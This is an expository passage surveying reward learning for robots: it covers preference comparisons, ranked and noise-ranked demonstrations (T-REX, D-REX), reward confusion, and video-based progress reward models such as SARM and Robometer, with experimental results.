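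The researchers tested the method on 16 supermarket checkout tasks, such as moving a knife past a person or an egg carton across a counter. They used an expert's ratings of 1,300 trajectories to score the robot's top choice on a scale where 1 is perfect. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the method averaged 0.89, compared with 0.57 for hand-written preferences and 0.45 for a version of maximum margin planning that treated each improvement as the best possible trajectory. If a user improves A to B and later B to C, that version has to rank both B and C above everything else, and these contradictions accumulate.

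In another study, five people trained a Baxter robot on ten tasks. Each task took an average of 5.5 minutes and required about three clicks and two physical corrections. The participants rated their own results 3.8 out of 5 on average.

### Comparisons on robots in 2025 and 2026

Newer research also treats a correction as better than what it replaced, not as the best possible behaviour. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned 876 corrections from 120 people into comparisons by ranking each corrected path above the path the robot had planned. They also used the timing of the correction. One version assumed that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, and another that it improved to a peak and then got worse. The first assumption reverses the one used for the folding videos.

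The corrected paths were more useful for inferring the person's goal, and the behaviour before the intervention was more useful for predicting when someone would intervene. Using both kinds of data worked well on both tests, including for people who weren't in the training data. *OHP-RL* (2026) also treats interventions as preferences, but uses them to guide the robot's policy more directly while the robot is still practising.

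The number of questions people must answer remains a bottleneck. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that starts from an existing reward and uses comparisons to learn only a correction to it, much as DemPref starts from a demonstration. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests ways of choosing informative comparisons on 12 simulated tasks and also uses recordings from real robots. The researchers ranked successful attempts in the recordings above failed ones, so nobody had to answer questions. Many of the real datasets were unsuitable because they contained too few attempts or far more failures than successes.

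In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the qualities that matter, such as speed or care, and compare two robot runs on each one, instead of asking which run is better overall. The overall question has no clear answer if one robot folds a pair of shorts quickly and another folds them neatly. A single network learns a reward for every quality, taking the quality's written name as input and using the same loss as before. The reward at each moment can depend on everything the robot has done so far, so it is not Markovian.

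This method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used a single overall preference or recorded only success. The tests covered four real tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, and two simulated ones. Users can ask for a different balance of qualities without retraining the robot. The people comparing runs no longer have to weigh speed against neatness, but whoever sets the robot's targets still does.

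### Comparisons and the five questions

| | Christiano and colleagues | Bıyık and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What does the robot observe?** | Choices between short clips | Demonstrations, then choices between trajectories | A proposed trajectory and an improved one |
| **What is the choice set?** | The two clips | The trajectories shown, but for a demonstration everything the person could have done | The list the user looks through, or any change they could make to the arm's path |
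| **How rational are people?** | Noisily rational, with 10% random answers | Noisily rational, with more noise in demonstrations | Better than the proposal on average, with slack for mistakes |
| **What form does the utility have?** | A neural network that scores each step | A weighted sum of a few features | A weighted sum of many features of the whole trajectory |
| **Whose utility is it?** | That of the people comparing clips, guided by written instructions | One user's | One user's |

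The instructions influence the answer to the last question more than the table suggests. Christiano and colleagues gave their paid raters one or two sentences describing each task, so the Ant robot's upright posture reflects the wishes of whoever wrote those descriptions. Palan and colleagues told participants to reach the goal, avoid the block and keep the arm low. Their study shows that people can teach a robot an assigned goal with few questions. It is harder to check whether the robot has learned what those people would have wanted for themselves.

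## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

DemPref starts from a demonstration and then asks people about trajectories that the robot generates. Another way to combine demonstrations and preferences is to have someone rank the demonstrations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which takes a set of runs ordered from worst to best. None of the runs has to be good, and video is enough because the method uses states and not actions. Ranking 12 runs takes at most 66 comparisons, and the person's work is over before the robot starts practising.

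### From a ranking to a policy

T-REX works as follows:

1. The program picks two runs at random and cuts a clip of the same length from each. For simulated robots, a clip lasts 50 time steps.
2. It labels the clip from the higher-ranked run as the better one.
3. It uses thousands of such pairs to train a neural network that gives every state a reward, with the same Bradley–Terry loss as Christiano and colleagues.
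4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for a policy that earns as much of the learned reward as possible.

The first three steps are an ordinary classification problem, but the last needs a simulator or a robot to practise on.

Cutting 12 runs into clips gives 6,000 training pairs, but some of the labels are wrong, for example when the slow start of a good run is paired with a strong stretch of a worse one. For most of the Atari video games they tested, Brown and colleagues therefore started the clip from the better run no earlier in the game than the clip from the worse run. This avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the end of a bad one. It also pushes the network to give later states higher rewards, much as the folding videos do.

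The researchers also made some choices themselves. They hid the score and number of lives from the Atari networks, which could otherwise have read them off the screen. They also added a standard penalty for large motor forces to the robots' learned reward, although the penalty alone did not make any robot move forward.

### Why poor demonstrations can be enough

Suppose a walking robot can cover any whole number of metres from 0 to 10, with one possible run for each distance. Three demonstrations cover 1, 2 and 3 metres, and a person ranks the longer ones higher. The reward is w per metre.

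Maximum-entropy IRL looks for the w that makes the expected distance equal the demonstrated average of 2 metres. At w = 0 the expected distance is 5 metres, so w has to fall to about −0.38. The model then reproduces the demonstrators' average, and it does so by treating distance as a bad thing. (If most of the possible runs were shorter than 2 metres, w would be positive.)

Learning from the ranking goes differently:

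1. At w = 0, the model gives each of the three comparisons a probability of 50%.
2. Each comparison pushes w up by (1 − P) times the difference in distance. The total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.
3. A step of size 0.1 raises w to 0.2.
4. The best demonstration now scores 0.6, and a 10-metre run that nobody demonstrated scores 2. A robot that maximises this reward walks 10 metres.

The ranking does not prove that 10 metres is better than 3. For a distance d, a reward of 6d − d² gives the three demonstrations 5, 8 and 9, which is the right order, but it peaks at 3 metres and gives the 10-metre run −40. The straight line, which keeps rising past 3 metres, fits the ranking equally well, so the ranking is not enough to choose between them. With a neural network, the reward for longer runs depends on how the network generalises, so whether T-REX can outperform its demonstrations has to be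 tested experimentally.

### Simulated robots

The demonstrators in the main experiments were software agents whose training the researchers had stopped early, and the researchers ranked the demonstrations by their true reward. The table gives the distance each robot travelled. The comparison method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's.

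| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

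The one-legged Hopper learned from nine demonstrations in which it barely moved, yet it got nearly as far as a robot trained on the true reward. The four-legged Ant was the exception. It had 40 demonstrations, some of them fairly good, but did much worse than the best of them, and its learned reward matched the true reward less closely than the other robots' did.

Brown and colleagues also ranked the runs by when the learning agent produced them, treating the earliest as the worst. On most of these tests, this worked about as well as using the true ranking. A robot might therefore learn from watching someone practise, if the person is improving.

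### Atari games, and people as judges

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers used 12 demonstrations, again from partly trained agents. They first ranked the demonstrations by true score, then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge them. The workers saw two videos side by side with a short description of the game's goal, and chose the better one or "not sure". Each of the 66 pairs was shown in both orders, making 132 ordered pairs, and each ordered pair received six labels. The researchers took the majority vote and dropped pairs where it was a tie or "not sure", which left 54 to 59 labels per game.

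| Game | Correct human labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |
| Seaquest | 80% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Pong | 80% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Hero | 78% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Q*bert | 76% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Enduro | 59% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |

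T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with human labels. These scores somewhat overstate how well the method performs, because each is the best of three training runs.

Results on Enduro, a car-racing game, fell from among the best to almost nothing. Only 34 of its 58 labels were correct, which is little better than guessing, and Brown and colleagues attribute the drop to these errors. In a separate test, results on Hopper had held up with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. But label errors can't be the whole explanation, because results on Beam Rider were still good with only 34 of 54 labels correct.

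An agent can score highly even when the learned reward does not reflect the aim of the game. In Q*bert, the agent learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. No demonstration contained this trick, and the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

The researchers also tested demonstrations by human novices, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games, but scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. Like Hero, this game requires navigating a maze while pursuing several goals.

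### Making the ranking out of noise

Someone still has to rank the runs, and many collections of demonstrations come without a ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generate one automatically. Their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), has four steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state, which is called behavioural cloning.
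2. Run the copy many times. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise does what it learned.
3. Rank the runs by noise, with the noisiest at the bottom.
4. Give this ranking to T-REX.

Suppose the copy chooses the best action 60% of the time, and there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. If a fraction ε of its actions are replaced by random ones, it chooses a worse action about 1 − 0.6(1 − ε) of the time, which is 40% without noise, 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1. This assumes that the copy is equally reliable in every state. In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, average performance also fell almost steadily as the noise increased.

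Unlike T-REX, D-REX can't learn from video alone, because cloning requires recorded actions. It also replaces a person's judgement with the assumption that the demonstrator does better than chance. Adding noise disrupts everything deliberate in the behaviour, including bad habits. If someone always smooths a shirt twice when once would do, the second smoothing is most common in the least noisy runs, so the learned reward will probably favour it. A person ranking real demonstrations could rank those with the extra smoothing lower.

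### A condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also prove when a learned reward is certain to lead to something better than the demonstrations. They assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Success is guaranteed if

best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and d is the largest difference in any feature expectation between the best policy and the robot's.

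For example, let γ = 0.99, e = 0.01 and d = 1, so the right-hand side is 3. If the best possible return is 10, the robot is certain to beat a demonstrator who averages 6, but not one who averages 8. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat, provided the reward is equally accurate. Doubling e to 0.02 raises the right-hand side to 5, and the robot is no longer certain to beat the demonstrator who averages 6. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, and a robot may beat the demonstrator without meeting it.

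Rankings help by making e smaller. Under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison halves the set of wrong rewards that remain, so ten comparisons eliminate about 99.9% of them. But the comparisons in D-REX are not random, and many probably repeat the same information.

### How much is just staying alive?

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. From a single demonstration, it raised the true return on HalfCheetah from 188 to 973. On Hopper, it raised the return from 1,168 to 2,072, but GAIL did better, reaching 2,700.

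Agents can often score more in Atari games just by surviving longer, so the researchers checked their results by also training agents on a reward of 1 for every time step.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | 1 per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
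| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, rewarding an agent only for surviving was enough to beat the best demonstration, so beating it in these games is weak evidence that a method has learned what the player was trying to do. Beating the best demonstration in Enduro or Seaquest is better evidence, because an agent can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing.

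Both methods convert the learned Atari reward to a number between 0 and 1, so even a poor reward function rewards an agent for every step it survives. Surviving longer earns points in Beam Rider but not in Enduro, which may also explain the puzzle about human labels.

Some D-REX agents also sat idle at the start screen, collecting small rewards, until the researchers added runs of doing nothing to the bottom of the ranking. This fix relies on outside knowledge that doing nothing is bad, and it would be wrong for a task where the safest action is to wait.

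### When noise is a poor guide to quality

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not their size. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) prove that with one run at each of three levels, the loss is lowest when the middle run's total reward is halfway between the other two. Levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore lead to the same rewards as 0%, 50% and 100%, even though a run with 1% noise is nearly as good as one with none.

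In their tests, performance followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased, and the curve's shape differed between tasks. Their method estimates this curve using a first reward learned by IRL, then fits a new reward to it. On Ant, the new reward had a correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, compared with 0.62 for D-REX. On Hopper, the correlations were 0.94 and −0.02, so the D-REX reward was almost unrelated to the true one in that test.

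Chen and colleagues also tried their method on a real robot arm, which learned a topspin table-tennis stroke from five weak demonstrations. Its returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's and had more spin. But the comparison includes only successful strokes, and the robot succeeded in 75% of its attempts.

The exact curve may matter less than these results suggest. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) reports that, in later experiments with Chen and colleagues' method, most of the improvement over the demonstrations came from the rule that more noise means worse performance.

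Long tasks are harder. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) studied capture-the-flag, where two teams of boats try to steal each other's flags. Clips of a boat attacking and a boat defending are hard to compare because they show different parts of the task. The rule that the better clip must not start earlier than the worse one also stops the reward from dropping below its starting level, even though a losing team is worse off than when it began.

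Their method compares whole games, sampled at wide intervals, and discards pairs in which the noisier game had the better score. It also requires the learned reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at the start, and lower at the end of a lost game. In simulation, the learned reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while the D-REX reward showed no clear pattern. Crowley and colleagues then ran three games with real boats, which ended in a win, a loss and a draw. The boats followed a policy cloned from human play rather than one trained on the learned reward, so these games do not test whether the reward leads to better play.

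Learning from rankings also has limits that better noise cannot remove. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) construct datasets on which a reward learned from rankings stays wrong by a fixed amount, while their own method gets arbitrarily close to a correct answer. Their method needs different information, namely an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best. The proof does not show that such datasets are common. Kim and colleagues add that a ranking does not help when two demonstrators are equally good but at different things.

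### Features that only go along with rank

A reward can rank the demonstrations correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a robot feeds a patient, and three runs end with the spoon 20, 10 and 0 cm in front of the mouth. If x is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative when the spoon is behind it, then −|x| and −x both rank the runs correctly. But if the spoon ends 15 cm behind the mouth, −|x| gives a reward of −15, while −x gives +15, which is higher than for any of the three runs.

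Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found almost exactly this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They added different amounts of noise to a well-trained policy, as D-REX does to a copied one, but labelled the resulting runs with the true reward. Then they trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
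|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, since nearly all the training runs had approached from the front. The reaching arm folded up and spun because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the data. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so training the policies for longer would not have helped.

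The usual check is accuracy on comparisons held back from training. It didn't reveal the problem because those comparisons came from the same kinds of run as the training data. Adding realistic noise to the labels made the policies much worse, while accuracy stayed high. When the researchers hid the food's position from the reward network, the feeding robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time.

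Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching arm's performance. It did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant but the network had used it wrongly. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake reward confusion, and compares it to a video game agent that learns to run right instead of getting the coin, because the coin is always on the right.

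T-REX and D-REX are vulnerable to such mistakes because they are meant to take the robot beyond its demonstrations, where the reward is untested. In Christiano and colleagues' method, people keep judging the robot's current behaviour, so someone would see the spoon behind the patient's head and rate that behaviour lower. Tien and colleagues likewise suggest collecting new comparisons during training, but they explored this only briefly. When they instead penalised the robot for straying from the training data, its performance got worse.

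*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) updates the learned score during practice without asking people about each new behaviour. The program estimates how skilled each demonstrator is and how likely each action is to be good, and keeps revising the score using the robot's own runs. In simulation this worked even when only 5–15% of each demonstrator's actions were good, but the program needed at least one answer from an expert to identify which group of actions was good.

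*TROFI* (2025) uses T-REX more cautiously. The researchers rank only some of the runs in a fixed dataset, then use the learned reward to score every state in the dataset. The reward therefore has to generalise to the unranked runs before it scores any new behaviour.

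## Reward models that read task progress from video

T-REX and D-REX need a ranking of whole runs, which must come from a person or from added noise. The frames of a successful video are already in order, and roboticists now use that order to train models that estimate how far a task has advanced. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, explain that a reward given only at the end of a successful attempt can't show whether a particular movement helped, did nothing or undid earlier work. A robot practising on shirts could fail for hours without receiving any reward, whereas a progress score rewards it for getting the shirt flat.

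Zhu's group had already assumed in its shirt-folding studies that later states are better. Newer models apply this assumption to far more video, and much of the work on them concerns cases where it fails.

### Ranking every pair of frames

In *Rank2Reward*, Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) pick two frames from the same successful video and label the later one as better. They fit a utility u to these pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used for human answers.

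A video of 100 frames supplies 4,950 pairs without any labeling. Because nobody chose between the frames, the scores reflect how consistently one state follows another rather than how strongly people prefer it. If one state comes after another in 73% of the pairs, the best-fitting scores differ by 1, however much people care about the difference. If it always comes later, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the gap the network learns depends on details such as training time.

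The researchers turn the utility u(s) into a reward by setting the utility of the starting state to 0. The probability that a state s is ahead of the start is then p(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−u(s))), and the reward is log p(s).

This reward is unreliable for states that don't appear in any of the videos. In the researchers' maze example, which used 20 demonstrations, the ranking gave high scores to places that no demonstrator had visited, so a robot that kept moving to higher-scoring places would not necessarily reach the goal.

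Their remedy is a second network, a classifier, which estimates the probability D(s) that a state came from the videos and not from the robot's own practice. The ratio D/(1 − D) then estimates how much more common the state is in the videos than in practice. The full reward is

r(s) = log p(s) + α log(D(s)/(1 − D(s))),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose α is 1 and the task is to open a drawer.

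| State | u | log p | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer closed, at the start | 0 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Drawer half open | 1 | −0.31 | 0.5 | −0.31 |
| Drawer open | 3 | −0.05 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Arm wedged behind the cabinet, in no video | 4 | −0.02 | 0.05 | −2.96 |

The ranking alone would send the arm behind the cabinet. The classifier prevents this, and the program keeps retraining it as the robot makes mistakes in new places. However, this keeps the robot close to what the demonstrators did, so the method is not designed to far outperform them, as T-REX is.

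The classifier term alone is close to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), so a comparison with GAIL shows what the ranking adds. Yang and colleagues trained a real robot arm on six tasks.

| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance from goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | Final distance from goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Pushing around an obstacle | Practice steps needed | 4,391 | Failed |
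| Opening a drawer | Practice steps needed | 6,079 | Failed |
| Sweeping | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Practice steps needed | 79 | Failed |

Even the harder tasks took less than two hours of practice. The simulated results were more mixed. Rank2Reward did best on four of eight tasks and about as well as the best alternative on two. On the other two, pushing an object and opening a door, it did worse than a method that matches the robot's whole trajectory to a demonstrated one.

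### When people search before they succeed

Rank2Reward assumes that demonstrators always move towards the goal. In *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020) had already studied a task where this isn't true. Someone looking for a tumour with an ultrasound probe slides it around, presses harder or softer, and may lose a good view before finding it again.

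The researchers recorded ten demonstrations in which a person guided a robot arm by hand to search for a lump of Blu Tack in a container of gel. They sampled 50,000 pairs of images and assumed that the later image in each pair was more likely than not to be the better one. They also required similar images to have similar rewards, so a clear view of the lump halfway through a search gets a high reward, as does a similar view at the end. This second requirement is essential, because the reward simply rose with time when the researchers removed the part of the network that keeps it from reacting to trivial differences between images.

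They first compared temporal ranking with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in a simulated grid. When the demonstrators went straight to the goal, the two methods earned almost the same average return, 9.5 and 9.6. When the demonstrators first had to search for the goal, temporal ranking earned 7.4, maximum-entropy IRL earned 3.3, and a model in which reward rises linearly with time earned 2.8. Maximum-entropy IRL assigns high reward to whatever appears often in the demonstrations, and demonstrators who are searching spend most of their time away from the goal.

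Each method then guided 15 real scans. Temporal ranking found the lump consistently, while maximum-entropy IRL failed more often and tended to produce off-centre views. The final images averaged 0.25 with temporal ranking and 0.12 with maximum-entropy IRL on a scale fitted to 5,000 human comparisons of images.

Allowing for noise in the time order helps when setbacks happen at different moments in different demonstrations, but not when every demonstration includes the same setback, such as emptying a drawer before tidying it.

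### Stages in place of the clock

Many later models skip the pairwise comparisons and label frame t of a T-frame video with the progress t/T. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) show in *SARM* that this works badly for folding T-shirts, because flattening a shirt takes a few movements in one run and many in another. The label for a fully flattened shirt can therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

SARM (Stage-Aware Reward Modeling) uses the stages of the task to produce more consistent labels:

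1. Annotators watch each run and mark where every stage, such as flattening or folding, begins and ends.
2. The program calculates ᾱₖ, the average share of a run that stage k takes up.
3. A frame in stage k gets the label ᾱ₁ + … + ᾱₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖτ, where τ is the fraction of that stage's time that has passed.

Suppose there are two runs and two stages. Run A spends 12 seconds flattening and 48 folding, and run B spends 72 seconds flattening and 48 folding. Flattening takes up 20% of run A and 60% of run B, so its average share is 40%.

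| Moment | t/T, run A | t/T, run B | Stage label, both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt flat | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Halfway through folding | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Shirt folded | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Within a stage, the label still rises with elapsed time, so it rises even while someone trying to flatten the shirt pulls it out of shape.

The training data are 700 recordings of a remotely controlled two-armed robot folding T-shirts, 200 labeled with detailed stages and 500 with coarse ones. Two networks take recent camera frames and the robot's joint positions as input. The first predicts the current stage, and the second predicts progress within it.

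In the main experiment, Chen, Yu and colleagues used the score to decide which parts of a larger set of demonstrations the robot should copy. A short stretch of a demonstration gets full weight if progress rises clearly, partial weight if it rises slightly, and no weight if it falls. The researchers weighted 200 hours of folding demonstrations this way and used them to fine-tune π0, a pretrained robot policy. Each policy then made 12 attempts at folding a flat shirt and 12 at folding a crumpled one.

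| Training | Flat shirt | Crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all 200 hours | 1/12 | 0/12 |
| Copy only runs shorter than two minutes | 7/12 | 0/12 |
| Weight by ReWiND, an earlier progress model | 6/12 | 3/12 |
| Weight by SARM | 10/12 | 8/12 |

Discarding the slow runs needs no reward model and produced much of the improvement on flat shirts, and the gap between 7 and 10 successes could easily be chance. The result for crumpled shirts is much stronger. Demonstrations of that task vary most in quality, and filtering by run time can't identify the moments when someone correctly judged that the shirt was flat enough to fold. Sunday's Memo robot has since folded laundry far more reliably, so these figures are useful for comparing training methods, not for judging what robots can do.

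### Steps that undo progress

Recordings of successful work contain few setbacks, so a model trained only on them tends to predict progress even when there is none. To counter this, SARM plays part of a video backwards and labels it with falling progress, a method taken from ReWiND.

Chen, Yu and colleagues tested this on 36 attempts by real robots, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. SARM classified 35 correctly. Without the rewound clips, it classified 30 correctly and overrated attempts that had gone wrong. The clips made almost no difference to the error on held-out human demonstrations (0.009 with them and 0.008 without), so testing only on those demonstrations would not have shown that the clips helped.

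A folding video played in reverse shows a shirt unfolding neatly, which rarely happens when a robot fails. It doesn't show failures such as a dropped shirt or a sleeve caught in the gripper. Training on reversed videos also teaches the model that unfolding always reduces progress, even when a badly folded shirt has to be unfolded to fix it.

Unfolding a badly folded shirt to start again can lower the progress score. Whether this does any harm depends on how the robot uses the score. Suppose progress is 0.5 for a badly folded shirt, 0.4 for a flat one and 1 for a well-folded one. If the robot's reward at each step is the change in progress, unfolding the shirt gives −0.1 and refolding it well gives +0.6. Without discounting, the total reward for any sequence of steps is the final progress minus the initial progress, which is 0.5 here, so a robot that plans to the end of the task will accept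 the temporary loss. A robot that copies demonstrations weighted by SARM will not learn to unfold the shirt from this example, because the unfolding has a weight of zero.

A model also needs some memory to recognise a setback. A flat shirt looks the same before the first fold and after someone has undone a bad one. Zhang and colleagues call progress a "history-dependent task state". Many models therefore take several recent frames or the whole run so far as input.

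### Learning from failed runs

A model would learn more from real failures than from successful videos played in reverse. But real failures are hard to label, because nobody can say what percentage of the task a robot has completed ten seconds into an attempt that never succeeds. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses failed runs only in comparisons, so it doesn't need a completion percentage for them.

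Robometer is a single reward model for many tasks and robots, trained on over a million recordings, including simulations, videos of people and data from 21 types of robot. It builds on a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, so a user can describe the task in words. The model predicts the progress at each frame, whether the task is complete, and which of two videos shows the task done better. Completion needs its own prediction because a nearly finished job may still be a failure. In a shirt-folding test in *RARM* (2026), for example, two robot arms must fold the shirt across, rotate it and fold it again, so a robot that makes only the first fold has failed.

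For successful runs, the progress label is t/T. The comparisons come from three sources, none of which requires a person to watch the videos and judge them:

- a successful run ranks above a failed run of the same task
- a video of the requested task ranks above a video of a different task
- a clip ranks above a partly or fully rewound version of itself

Every clip has eight frames, so the model can't use a video's length as a clue to its quality.

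Liang and colleagues measured how much each component adds, using recordings from scenes that were not in the training data. One measure is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. The other, Kendall's τ, measures how well the ranking by the model's final scores matches the true order of failed, mediocre and successful runs.

| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
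|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first measure hardly changes while the second doubles. A model can therefore track elapsed time almost perfectly in good videos and still be poor at distinguishing good work from bad, the ability a robot needs when it practises.

The researchers then trained a real robot arm with Robometer's rewards, starting from π0. On a one-stage task, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With RoboReward, another reward model that gives scores from 1 to 5, the rate reached 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

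Robometer is weaker on cloth. In a failure-detection test on seven tasks, its average F-score was 0.81, but it scored 0.58 on folding a towel, the same as a simple method based on the robot's uncertainty about its next action. Video also doesn't show how firmly a gripper holds an object, so Robometer may miss a failing grasp until the object falls.

### A general model or a specialised one

The strongest test of Robometer on folding comes from a competitor, *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which extends SARM to ten tasks with a single model. Nearly all household tasks consist of the same basic movements, such as pulling and pouring, so the researchers trained a network to recognise 21 of them. The recognised movement replaces SARM's hand-marked stage and determines which of its specialised parts the model uses.

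SARM2 predicts the fraction of the run that remains, so its labels again depend on elapsed time, which SARM's labels were designed to avoid. The researchers found this target easier to adapt to robot attempts of varying length. The stage is now only an input to the model, and rewound frames help prevent the model from simply learning to count time.

To compare rewards, the researchers started from a policy already trained on the demonstrations by reinforcement learning, using rewards from SARM2. The robot then practised for three rounds, with a different reward in each version of the experiment. Before the practice rounds, people labelled about 100 of the robot's attempts, which the researchers used to adapt both SARM2 and Robometer.

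| Training | Shorts, flat | Shorts, crumpled | Cleaning a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations only | 1/12 | 0/12 | 4/20 |
| Starting policy | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Practice, reward for success only | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Practice, adapted Robometer | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| Practice, SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

Rewarding only success did not help with crumpled shorts. Just flattening them takes about three minutes, and one signal at the end can't show which movements were useful. SARM2 did better than Robometer on all three tests, although with 12 attempts the differences on shorts are uncertain. Each group also tested its own model on tasks it chose. SARM2 had three cameras, the robot's joint positions and training on these ten tasks from the start. For a robot with a different body, SARM2's developers would have to define a new set of movements and retrain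 the model, whereas Robometer gave useful rewards on robots not in its training data.

### Videos of people for robots that learn

SARM and SARM2 learn from recordings of the robot itself, so they avoid the difference between a human hand and a gripper. But they don't use video of people, which is the cheapest source of data.

Yang and colleagues tried their ranking on 20,000 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday activities, using the last frame of each clip as its goal. They plotted the scores for four clips that were not in the training data. The score generally rose as a clip approached its own goal, but not when the goal came from another clip. They did not train a robot with these scores, and they list the difference between human and robot bodies as an unsolved problem. The classifier adds to this problem because, if every video shows a human hand, it can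 recognise the robot's states by the gripper alone and will penalise all of them, however well the robot is doing.

Robometer trains on both human and robot videos, including recordings of people and robots doing the same tasks, to encourage the model to ignore who is performing the task. Comparisons between videos of different tasks also help, because the model can't use the type of hand to identify the requested task if people and robots both appear on each side. The model also worked on test recordings that included human hands. However, the main ablation experiments removed the comparisons and the failed runs but kept the human videos, so they don't show how much a robot gains from watching people.

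### Preferences written as rules

A progress score describes how a task usually goes. It doesn't show that one person washes an apple before cutting it and another doesn't, since both videos end with a cut apple. Yixin Zhu, first author on the sitting study, has worked with a newer group on inferring such habits and stating them in words.

*Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents 5,000 tests set in 50 simulated homes, shops and offices. The tests cover 290 preferences: 75 about details such as how full to pour a glass, 135 about choices such as where to store food, and 80 about the order of tasks. In each test, a model typically sees three demonstrations of the same preference, in different scenes or with different objects. It then receives a vague instruction in a new scene, such as "prepare an apple", and must write a plan that fits the preference.

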